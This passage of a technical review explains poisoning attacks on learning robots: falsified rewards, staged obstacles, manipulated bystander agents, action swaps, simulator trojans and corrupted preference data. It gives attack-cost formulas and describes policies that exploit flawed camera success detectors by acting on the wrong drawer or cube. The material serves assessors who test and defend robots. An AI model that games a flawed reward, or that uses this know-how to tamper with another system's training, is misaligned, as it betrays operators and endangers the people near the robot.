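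An attacker may also be satisfied with any of several similar behaviours, such as tossing the bottle faster than a certain speed. A version of the program allows for this by accepting more than one action in each state, as long as the resulting policies visit the same states. If they don't, the assessor has to test each policy separately. A negative result for one exact target doesn't rule out an attack aimed at a slightly different one.

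### What the attack costs without inside knowledge

A black-box attacker has to estimate the quantities in the program first. In the attack that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose, this takes two stages:

1. For the first T₁ episodes, the attacker supplies rewards that make the target policy look best. The learner follows it, and the attacker records the true rewards before replacing them.
2. The attacker uses these records to estimate how much better each alternative really is, then calculates a fixed penalty for it. From then on, the attacker mostly pays only for departures, plus a limited correction for the false rewards given earlier.

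A longer first stage improves the estimates but costs more. Leaving out the factors that don't depend on the number of episodes, the total is about

T₁ + √(T · T₁) + T / √T₁

The best choice is T₁ proportional to √T, which gives a cost of order T^(3/4). The next table compares the growth rates, again without those factors.

| Growth of the cost | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes | Cost per episode, second case |
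|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | about 31,600 | 0.032 |
| T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

An assessor can't use these rates to estimate how much a real attack would have to change the rewards. The full formula for the guaranteed limit multiplies T^(3/4) by d^(3/2), by the number of steps per episode to the power 5/2, and by the number of states. For a small task with 10 features, 10 steps per episode and 20 states, the limit would fall below the total change from altering every reward by 1 only after about 160 quadrillion episodes. A real attack may need far less change than the limit.

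The proof also assumes that the first stage succeeds and that the attacker sees enough varied experience to make good estimates. If either stage fails, the procedure returns "non-attackable", although a different attack might still work. Wang, Xu and Wang warn that when the estimates are poor, their two-stage test for one-step tasks can wrongly label a task attackable or non-attackable. They add that the rewards change noticeably between the two stages, so an operator who monitors rewards over time might detect the attack.

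### Trials on simulated robots

Few real tasks are exactly linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a method called CTRL to learn features that make a simulated task approximately linear. They then ran the test on the learned version and attacked it with full knowledge of its features and weights.

The attacker wanted Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, to run backwards, the car in MountainCar to climb the wrong hill, and the learner in Pendulum to hold the pendulum out sideways instead of upright. In FrozenLake, a small grid, the attacker tried to keep the learner from its goal. For each task, the researchers collected 100 learned versions with a positive gap and 100 without one, and trained for up to 20,000 episodes on each.

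They checked each prediction by testing whether the total change to the rewards grew more slowly than a straight line fitted to the start of the attack, and whether the learner ended up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the result matched the prediction.

| Task | Attack predicted to work: cost levelled off | Attack predicted to work: behaviour learned | Attack predicted to fail: cost kept rising | Attack predicted to fail: behaviour not learned |
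|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The test was less reliable when it predicted an attack would fail, and wrongly predicting failure is the more dangerous error when judging a robot's safety. In MountainCar, the learner showed the behaviour the attacker wanted in 12% of the versions classed as robust.

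The checks were also fairly crude. Half-Cheetah counted as running backwards if its average velocity was negative, however slowly it moved. In FrozenLake, an attack counted as successful if the learner failed to reach the goal, which might happen without an attack. If the amount of poisoning is still rising after 20,000 episodes, it might level off later.

### What a verdict means for a real robot

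Both halves of the trial used the same simulated Half-Cheetah, task and attacker's aim, and differed only in the learned features. CTRL produces somewhat different features each time it runs, and the researchers stopped some runs early and adjusted the settings by hand until they had enough versions of each kind. They note that the versions become more alike as training continues. Some of the robustness may therefore have come from features that weren't fully trained, and might disappear with more training.

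Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that a result for the learned version of a task may not hold for the original. Yet they conclude that their test accurately predicts whether attacks will succeed in the original environments, and they call intrinsic robustness a strong safeguard. Their trials support only the narrower claim that the test usually predicts what happens to a learner that uses the same features.

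Errors in the features are the main concern. In a separate experiment on artificial linear tasks, the researchers added noise to different parts of the program. Noise in the reward weights rarely changed the verdict when the gap was more than 0.1 from zero. For smaller gaps, agreement fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities never reversed a verdict, but even small errors in the features often did. A robot that learns from camera images has to learn its features, which may keep changing during training, so a verdict from the start could be out of date by the end.

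An assessor can still use the test as a warning by learning the features several times, running the program on each version for several harmful behaviours, and treating any positive gap as a sign of exposure. Finding only negative gaps is weaker evidence, because the proof of robustness concerns a particular linear learner, LSVI-UCB, with a setting chosen for the proof. A fleet robot typically uses deep networks, which nobody has shown to resist attack in the same way.

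Even a correct negative result rules out only attacks in which the amount of tampering per episode falls towards zero. In a short training run, an attacker may be able to keep tampering at a constant rate. If a four-hour fleet run yields about 1,000 labels, falsifying 5% of them takes only 50 false labels. The test also assumes that the attacker can change only rewards, so it doesn't cover bystanders who move the objects.

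## Accounting for people and objects that change the world instead of the reward

A bystander can rarely edit a robot's reward, but may be able to block the robot's path, move an object it needs or undo its work. The robot then records the correct reward for a situation the bystander has staged.

Undoing a task changes the success label only if it happens before the operator or camera labels the attempt. If someone takes a bottle off the shelf before then, the attempt correctly counts as a failure. Taking it a minute after the attempt is labeled a success changes only the starting scene of the next attempt.

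### Making one route fail more often

The delivery robot in the section on stored datasets succeeds on 95% of its runs along route A and 80% along route B, so it prefers A. Suppose that someone who wants it to use B steps into the corridor on a share q of its runs along A, and that every blocked run fails. Then

success rate on A = 0.95 × (1 − q)

This falls below 0.80 when q exceeds 0.158, so the person has to block about one run in six.

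How quickly the robot switches depends on how it weighs old experience. If it averages all its runs and already has 950 successes in 1,000 on A, the person must block the next 188 runs. If it uses a learning rate of 0.1, two blocked runs in a row are enough, because its estimate for A falls from 0.95 to 0.855 and then to about 0.77. After the switch, a robot that still tries A in 5% of its runs does so 50 times in 1,000, and the person needs to block only about eight of those.

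The person could help the robot along route B instead. They would have to rescue it in more than 150 of every 1,000 runs, or over three quarters of B's failures, for as long as the robot used the route. As with false labels, the attack that takes more work is harder to notice, because the success rate doesn't fall.

### The smallest change to the world

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) treat this kind of interference as an optimisation problem. The attacker knows the rewards and the transitions (where each action leads), but not the learning algorithm, and looks for the smallest change to either the rewards or the transitions that makes the target policy earn at least ε more per step than any other policy.

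Comparing the target with every other policy soon becomes impossible. A task with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, which is more than a billion billion billion. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the target's "neighbours", which differ from it in a single state. In this task there are 100 of them. For each neighbour, they calculate how much value the alternative action has to lose:

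χ(s, a) = (neighbour's average reward − target's average reward + ε) / share of time the neighbour spends in s

If the result is negative, χ is 0, because the target is already far enough ahead.

An attacker who can edit rewards simply subtracts χ from the reward for each alternative action. This always works, though a smaller change may also do. If the attacker measures cost by the largest single change, then

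½ · overlap · largest χ ≤ smallest cost ≤ largest χ

The overlap is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how similar the outcomes of the two most different actions are. It is low when the robot's choices largely determine where it ends up.

An attacker who can edit only transitions makes the alternative actions lead more often to the worst state, and leaves the target actions alone. Apart from a safety margin, the share of outcomes to redirect is

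value the action must lose / value it would lose if it always led to the worst state

For route A, this is 0.15 / 0.95 = 0.158, the same share as before.

### Why changing transitions is harder

An attacker who changes rewards can lower them without limit, but one who changes transitions can't make an outcome worse than the worst state. If the formula gives a share above 1, redirecting outcomes this way isn't enough. If all states and actions earn nearly the same reward, no change to the transitions can give the target policy a lead of ε. With success labels, blocking a behaviour has the same limit as falsely labelling it a failure, because a behaviour that always fails can at best tie with a blocked one.

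The best attack is also harder to calculate. When only rewards change, the attacker can work out in advance how much time each policy spends in each state. Changing the transitions changes those times too, and the problem is no longer convex, so a search may settle on an attack that isn't the best. The problem becomes convex again if the attacker doesn't change the outcomes of target actions.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks on a chain of four states. Two states gave a reward of 0.5, one gave −0.5, and the researchers varied the fourth state's reward between −5 and 5. A move left or right worked 90% of the time and otherwise put the learner in a random state. The attacker wanted the learner to always move right. Reward attacks worked at every margin up to 1, but transition attacks became impossible when the margin exceeded 0.85.

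The cost bounds are too far apart to be very informative about this task. The overlap is 0.1, so the lower bound for reward attacks is a twentieth of the upper bound. For transition attacks, the lower bound is also multiplied by 0.0001, the minimum fraction of its original probability that each outcome had to keep.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), a longer version of the paper, added a discount factor of 0.99 and let the attacker change rewards and transitions together. In the chain, transition attacks then failed above a margin of 0.75. The joint attack could require much smaller changes than either kind alone. The table shows how long each attack took to compute.

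| What the attacker changes | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.01 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| Transitions | 3.09 seconds | 126.97 seconds |
| Both | 8.35 seconds | 273.20 seconds |
| Both, but never for target actions | 0.06 seconds | 1.27 seconds |

The advantage of a joint attack depends on the weights the researchers chose, which were 3 for each unit of change in reward and 1 for each unit of change in probability. With those weights, lowering the value of route A by 0.15 takes a weighted change of 0.45 through the reward but only 0.30 through the transitions, where 0.15 of the probability moves from "success" to "failure" and both the decrease and the increase count. A bystander who can't reach the reward can only change the transitions.

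The researchers also attacked learners during training, and the amount of tampering followed the pattern already described for false rewards. Average tampering per step kept falling only if the attacker left target actions alone and the learner made fewer and fewer mistakes.

### When the attacker is another agent in the room

Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker set the probability of each outcome directly, but a person in a corridor can only stand, walk or reach for something. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker with this limitation. The attacker changes the usual behaviour of a second agent that shares the task with the learner, and the learner adapts to the change. The attacker is penalised for the total change in the probabilities of the second agent's actions. This setup is the closest formal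 model of a person who shares a space with a robot.

Their simplest example uses abstract actions, but it can also be set in a corridor. A robot must choose a side before it sees where a person will stand. Passing on the free side earns 1, trying the blocked side earns 0, and waiting earns 0.6. The person usually stands on the left, so the robot has learned to pass on the right. An attacker who controls the person wants to make waiting the robot's best choice by at least 0.05.

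If the person stands on the left with probability p, passing on the right earns p on average and passing on the left earns 1 − p. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the person cannot make waiting the best choice if it is worth 0.5 or less, and the attack can work only if it is worth at least 0.55. If waiting is worth 0.6, the person can succeed by standing on the left 55% of the time and on the right 45%. Always standing on the same side would fail, because the robot would learn to pass on the other. Someone who could edit rewards would only have to raise the reward for waiting to 1.05.

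Other people may use the corridor too. Mohammadi and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls only part of the second agent's behaviour. If everyone else stands on the left and the attacker always stands on the right, the attack works only if the robot meets the attacker in at least 45% of its encounters. This assumes that the robot can't tell the attacker from other people.

In larger tasks, even finding out whether an attack exists can be difficult. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard, which means that no known method answers it quickly in every case. An assessor may still be able to settle it for a small task like the corridor. If an attack exists, its cost is at least

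½ · (1 − γ) · largest χ / (largest reward + γ · largest value)

χ is an alternative's lead over the target action when the second agent behaves normally, with no margin added. In the corridor, passing on the right leads waiting by 0.4. There is only one decision, so γ is 0 and the bound is ½ × 0.4 / 1 = 0.2. The actual total change in probability is 0.9, because the probability of standing on the left falls by 0.45 and that of standing on the right rises by the same amount.

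The researchers also give an upper bound on the attack's cost for tasks in which the second agent affects the learner's rewards but not where it goes next. They start with the behaviour that favours the target most, which in the corridor is choosing a side by coin toss. The attacker needs to move only part of the way from normal behaviour towards it. The person in the corridor has to go 90% of the way, so the bound is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. This is twice the true cost because the bound allows for the largest possible difference between two behaviours.

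Mohammadi and colleagues tested the approach in four simulated tasks. In one, which comes close to physical blocking, the learner moves along a line towards a goal at position 3 and can't pass through the second agent. The attacker wants the learner to stop between 2.25 and 2.75, just short of the goal. When the researchers gave enough weight to the attack's success, a trained attacker got closer to this result than one that followed a fixed rule of moving to the target position. Both departed from the second agent's normal behaviour by about the same amount.

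In a two-dimensional version, the second agent couldn't easily block the way, so the researchers penalised the learner whenever the two came close. A designer who penalises a robot for approaching people may give bystanders a similar influence over what the robot learns.

The other tasks were a nine-state navigation problem and a warehouse where the attacker controlled customer demand to change how a manager restocked. In both, attacks became harder as the required margin grew or the attacker's influence shrank. Beyond a certain point, the algorithms found no successful attack.

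### Changing the ground or the wind

*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) describes an attacker who knows neither the task nor the learning algorithm and can change only physical conditions. One neural network condenses the learner's observed movements into a summary of how the learner behaves and how the world responds. A second network uses this summary to choose the next change.

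In one simulated task, the learner crossed hilly terrain, where the ground's height affected whether each move succeeded. The attacker wanted it to go around the edge instead of taking the best route. The attack eventually made the learner take the attacker's chosen action in every target state. The altered terrain deviated from the original by 54% when the attacker ignored the size of the changes, 45% with a light penalty on the size of the changes, and 40% with a heavier one. However, the attacker needed about 800 training episodes with the heavier penalty and 300 with the lighter one.

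In another task, the attacker used wind to make a simulated spacecraft hover near a flag instead of landing. The attacker could adjust the wind every 80 episodes. One learner learned to hover within two adjustments, another within three, and a third within ten. The first two kept hovering after the wind returned to normal.

The attacker didn't need inside knowledge, but training the attack for the hilly terrain took about 23 hours on a graphics processor, with a simulated learner that the attacker could restart at will. A bystander in a real building has no such learner to practise on, and people would notice if 40% of the floor changed.

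### Changing what the robot actually does

An attacker can change the executed action without touching the robot's software, for instance by pushing its arm. Sun and colleagues give the example of extra force on a steering wheel turning a decision to steer 90 degrees into a turn of 100. They exclude attacks that edit the action in the learner's records because a learner can easily defend against those, presumably by keeping its own copy.

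Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two ways to swap actions. In the first, the attacker exchanges the best action with the target action. When the bottle robot chooses to toss, it places the bottle instead, and vice versa. The robot learns to choose "toss", yet 80% of its bottles still land safely on the shelf. The success rate looks normal until the attacker stops and the robot starts tossing bottles. But the attacker has to swap commands on nearly every attempt.

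The second attack leaves target actions alone and replaces all others with the worst available action. It fails if the target is the worst action. If a robot can only place or toss a bottle, the attacker can at most turn every placing into a toss, which makes the two options appear equally successful. If the robot can also drop the bottle, which never succeeds, the attacker can turn placings into drops. Placing then appears to succeed 0% of the time and tossing 30%.

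Liu and Lai prove that the expected number of swaps is at most the learner's regret divided by the smallest gap between the target and the worst action. The gap here is 0.3, so attacking a robot with a total regret of 100 successes would take at most about 333 swaps on average. They also design a version for an attacker who doesn't know the task at the start. Against one standard Q-learning algorithm, the number of swaps this version makes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

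### Tests on physical robots

There is no known experiment in which someone staged a physical robot's surroundings while it was learning. In the closest experiments, researchers tampered with a simulator, trained a policy in it, and then ran that policy on a real robot.

In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used simulated objects that each have a visible shape and a simpler, invisible one that determines what happens when the gripper touches the object. They changed only the invisible one, so the policy learned to grasp a shape the real object doesn't have. In simulation, policies trained on altered versions of a sugar box, a mustard bottle and a mug succeeded about 90% of the time.

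The researchers then tested these policies on a real Franka arm, using 3D-printed objects with the correct shapes. The policies succeeded from 32% of the starting positions, compared with 93% for policies trained without tampering. The success rate fell from 100% to 10% for the sugar box, but only from 95% to 70% for the mug. The researchers placed the objects at known positions in all 360 trials, so the altered shapes probably caused the difference. The result shows that false physics can spoil a real robot's policy without any change to the reward, but not that a bystander could do the same by moving real objects.

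In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to plant a trojan. When a trigger appeared and the learner didn't take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaced the learner's next few actions with random ones. The attack neither read nor changed the rewards. On real hardware, the trigger made a wheeled Turtlebot drive into another robot and a Fetch robot crash and drop the ball it was carrying. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also reports tests of trojaned policies on a physical robot.

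### Comparing the channels

The table compares the ways to influence a learning robot. The last column is an inference from how each attack works.

| What the attacker changes | Can it teach any behaviour? | What the attacker needs | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards or labels | Yes, if rewards have no limits; not always with labels of 0 and 1 | Access to the signal | Labels that contradict the video |
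| Paths and objects | No; it fails if outcomes differ too little in reward | Presence during enough runs of the unwanted option | Correct labels, but more failures on one option; perhaps a person in view |
| Another agent's behaviour | No, and it may be hard to tell which behaviours are possible | A large share of the robot's encounters | Correct labels and encounters that look ordinary one at a time |
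| Ground, wind and other conditions | Unknown; it worked in two simulated tasks | Large changes and a learner to practise on | Correct labels, but the same commands produce different movements at different sites |
| Executed actions | Not if the target is the worst option, unless the attacker also changes target actions | Contact with the robot or access to its commands | Commands that don't match the measured movements |

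Comparing labels with video would catch only the first kind of attack. Counting failures separately for each route and site helps detect a blocked route. In the delivery example, the robot tries route A 50 times in 1,000 runs. Two or three of those attempts would fail without interference, and about ten would fail with it. Without interference, ten or more failures would occur in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 50 attempts.

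The count can't show intent, since a trolley left in the corridor would have the same effect. Avoiding a corridor that people often block is sensible, but it becomes a problem if the robot keeps avoiding the corridor after the obstruction is gone or starts avoiding it in places where it is clear. Pooling experience from many sites reduces this risk. If 16 equally busy sites share one estimate for route A, blocking every run at one of them lowers the success rate only from 95% to 89%, which is still better than route B. But a policy that recognises the site from its camera images could learn to avoid route A there.

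## Testing a learned success detector for errors that training will amplify

The staged scenes in the previous section produced correct labels, because a blocked robot had in fact failed. If a camera model assigns the labels, some scenes will produce false labels, and the robot may learn to seek those scenes out. An assessor has to identify which failures the model scores too highly and whether training will make them more common.

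### How a camera model scores an attempt

A vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text as input, can be used as a success detector. A developer gives it the instruction and a video of the attempt, and it returns a score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale, on which 1 means no change towards the goal and 5 means perfect completion.

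Public robot recordings mostly show successes, so a model trained on them has few failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to "clean the pot". They also cut videos short. Training on these examples reduced their smaller model's average error on a human-checked benchmark from 1.45 points to 0.85. Their larger model had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models they compared.

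An average error of 0.67 can come from a model that is one point off on two thirds of attempts, or from one that is exactly right on five attempts out of six but gives the sixth, a complete failure, the top score.

Lee and colleagues show three serious mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. It gave 5 points to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed. When the researchers asked for a description of that video, its description had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It gave only 2 points to an attempt that opened the drawer, and 5 points to one in which the robot still seemed to be holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged. The paper doesn't measure how often each kind of mistake occurs.

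The researchers then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward. The table shows its success rate over 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In simulation, too, more accurate detectors produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that a detector's accuracy on stored attempts is a good predictor of its value in training. But a success rate doesn't measure what the robot does when it fails.

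In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with the smaller RoboReward model, which often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% with their own detector, Robometer. For each video frame, Robometer estimates progress between 0 and 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Its training data contains over a million recordings, and the developers paired some of them with the instruction for a different task so that the model would learn to give no credit for doing the wrong task.

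### Learning to open the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that Robometer also rewards actions on the wrong object. (This is not the team that built HIL-SERL.) The study involved no attacker. The researchers used Robometer as its developers released it, and nobody falsified a label.

A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. The researchers counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and didn't complete the task. The policy first learned from demonstrations, then made 5,040 attempts in each training run. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate, at the end of each attempt, of the probability that the robot had succeeded. In the comparison runs, it was based on the simulator's measurement of how far the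 middle drawer had opened.

The researchers also ran some of the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each kind of reward. The last row of the table shows a repair explained later in this section.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
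| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with repair | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On the physical arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than those trained on true completion, though the size of this difference is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). These trials show that an error learned in simulation can carry over to a real robot, but the policies were not learning during the trials.

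Robometer's developers recommend instead rewarding progress, applying a penalty for every step and ending the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. This didn't help. In a related set of drawer attempts, the 0.6 threshold ended 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes. It also ended those failures earlier, so they incurred fewer step penalties.

### Why accuracy and rising success missed the problem

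Developers often measure a detector's accuracy by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On 512 attempts by the starting policy, Robometer reached 0.850, which looks good.

However, 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that opened neither drawer far enough to count. Robometer separated successes from these easily, at 0.914. Between successes and the 72 wrong-drawer failures, it reached only 0.539, little better than chance. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

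(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate figure for each kind of failure.

The success rate did not show the problem either, because training turned some attempts that had achieved nothing into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. *CriticHack* compared the same 512 test situations before and after training in five runs from a second starting policy. Across those runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

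Robometer's scores depend strongly on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. When the researchers rescored drawer videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and attempts that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Training on videos paired with instructions for other tasks had apparently not taught Robometer to tell two drawers apart. The team recommends training detectors on examples of the right action performed on the wrong object.

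### The reweighting rule

A simple rule predicts which outcomes training will make more common. It describes training that pushes a policy towards higher scores but also penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy under these two pressures keeps the starting policy's attempts but changes how often each one occurs:

new share of an outcome = old share × average of e^(score/β) for that outcome / average of e^(score/β) for all attempts

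The temperature β sets the balance between keeping the policy close to its starting behaviour and maximising its scores. A higher β keeps the policy closer to that behaviour.

The next table applies the rule to the starting shares in the drawer task, with a temperature of 0.5. The scores are illustrative, and every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score.

| Outcome | Old share | Score | e^(score/0.5) | Old share × weight | New share |
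|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.852 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.632 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 41% |

The weighted shares add up to 2.509, and dividing each by this total gives the new shares. The share of successes doubles, and the share of wrong-drawer failures rises by more than three quarters even though they score lower than successes. To gain share, these failures only need to score above the average, which is 0.38 here because many other failures score low.

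At high temperatures, only this comparison with the average matters. At low temperatures, the highest scores decide the result. With a temperature of 0.05, the same scores would give 77% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures, but if wrong-drawer failures scored 0.85 instead of 0.75, the result would be 31% successes and 69% wrong-drawer failures. *CriticHack* reports such a takeover under a more restricted kind of training, in which the robot could only choose among 24 fixed variations of its behaviour. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53 while successes fell from 10 to 4. An operator watching the success rate would have noticed the drop in both runs.

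In the main drawer experiment, Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. With the temperature chosen to match the observed rise in reward, the rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. The measured increases over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The rule correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer failures, probably because it only reweights attempts the starting policy already makes, while training also creates new behaviour.

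### A check before training

Since the rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, an assessor can apply it before training begins:

1. Run the starting policy in the scenes where it will train. The *CriticHack* team used between 120 and 512 attempts.
2. Sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. A simulator can do this automatically, and for a physical robot a person can watch the videos.
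3. Score every attempt with the detector.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so it should be compared with the average of all attempts. That average isn't the right comparison for every task. In a second task, a simulated robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the target less often.

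Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position. When a nearly red decoy stood there, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would favour the decoy. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, training removed wrong-object stacks altogether, as they had predicted. It also did so, again as predicted, in a third arrangement with the target in the first position and a decoy that was sometimes blue.

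The check was right in all nine of the team's main studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. It also flagged the videos from the physical arm, where Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 for all attempts. Successes averaged only 0.34, so Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures above successes on real images, although the sample contained just 10 of these failures and 13 successes.

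All nine studies used one of two simulated tasks, and the researchers knew which mistake to look for. An assessor has to think of the possible mistakes before testing for them, and rare ones may not appear in the test. If the robot handles the wrong object in 1% of attempts, there is about a 30% chance that the mistake will not appear in a test of 120 attempts. With 512 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

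### Removing the reward for the wrong object

If the check predicts a problem, training more gently only slows the problem down. *CriticHack* instead changed the video that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, it returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position and rendered the frames again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, it now appeared to have opened nothing.

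This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training then produced about the same results as training on the true completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

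A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, failed in the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer. Training under this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair works only in a simulator, where software can restore the position of every object, so a robot that learns in a shop would need another method. In the second set of drawer experiments, the team trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts and used it as the reward. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures didn't increase. The labels came from the simulator, but people could label a real robot's attempts, with the same risk of false labels as in HIL-SERL.

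### What a deliberate decoy could add

*CriticHack* used decoys to study a flaw, but the stacking results suggest how an attacker might exploit one. The error grew or vanished depending on which of two similar cubes was in which position, so someone who could arrange the objects could have influenced what the robot learned without tampering with the reward. What follows is inferred from the rule, since none of these studies tested a decoy placed to mislead a robot during training.

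A decoy could make the wrong action more frequent before training begins. Suppose someone places it where the robot already tends to reach, so that 15 in every 100 attempts change from other failures to wrong-object failures. In the worked example, the starting shares become 17.2% successes, 29.1% wrong-object failures and 53.7% other failures. With the same scores and temperature, training changes these to about 29%, 44% and 27%. The operator sees the success rate rise, even though the robot handles the wrong object more often than the right one.

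A decoy that closely resembles the target might also raise the detector's score for the wrong object. If that score rose from 0.75 to 0.85, wrong-object failures would reach 49%.

The attacker wouldn't have to be present for each attempt, unlike the person who blocks a corridor, because the decoy stays in place and the detector supplies the false reward. But the decoy would have to be present in a large share of training attempts, so pooling experience from many sites limits its effect, as it does with a blocked corridor. The attacker could also only reinforce an action that looks enough like the task to score well and that the robot already performs now and then. An assessor can prepare by repeating the check with decoys in several positions and colours, including objects that customers could plausibly leave there.

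A more sophisticated attacker might design an object to raise the score. The closest published attacks from 2026 target the policy instead of the detector. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patterned ball whose presence in the workspace makes a robot fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a patch that steers a robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. Both mislead the policy at run time, after it has been trained. It's unclear whether similar patterns would fool a success detector, or whether anyone has published such an attack. Developers who use a public detector, such as Robometer or RoboReward, should take the possibility seriously, because an attacker could test designs on an identical copy.

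### Poisoning the comparisons behind a detector

An attacker could also corrupt the detector's own training data. Many reward models learn from comparisons in which a person says which of two results is better. Liang and colleagues instead generated Robometer's comparisons automatically, ranking successful recordings above failed ones, recordings of the right task above those of another task, and normal videos above videos that ran partly backwards. Someone who filed a failed recording among the expert demonstrations could therefore falsify every comparison that used it.

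*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works out how many comparisons an attacker would have to reverse. Most of the analysis concerns a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, but a similar result holds for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Such a model estimates the probability that A is better than B as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

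A label favouring A pushes the weights towards A's features with strength 1 − P. If an attacker reverses the label, it pushes them towards B's features with strength P. The reversal therefore changes the push by (1 − P) + P = 1, whatever the model has learned so far. Because each reversed label adds a fixed push in a fixed direction, the attacker has to find a set of labels whose pushes add up to the desired change.

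Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, but the paper proves a limit on what K reversed labels can achieve:

largest combined push ≤ B · √(K + μ · K · (K − 1))

B is the strength of the strongest single push. μ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the two most similar pushes line up. Suppose B is 1 and the attacker can reverse ten labels. If all ten pushes point the same way, they can add up to 10. If they are all at right angles to each other, they can add up to only √10, or about 3.2. With μ = 0.2, the limit is √28, or about 5.3. If the attacker's goal needs a push stronger than this limit, no choice of ten labels will work. Otherwise, an attack may or may not exist.

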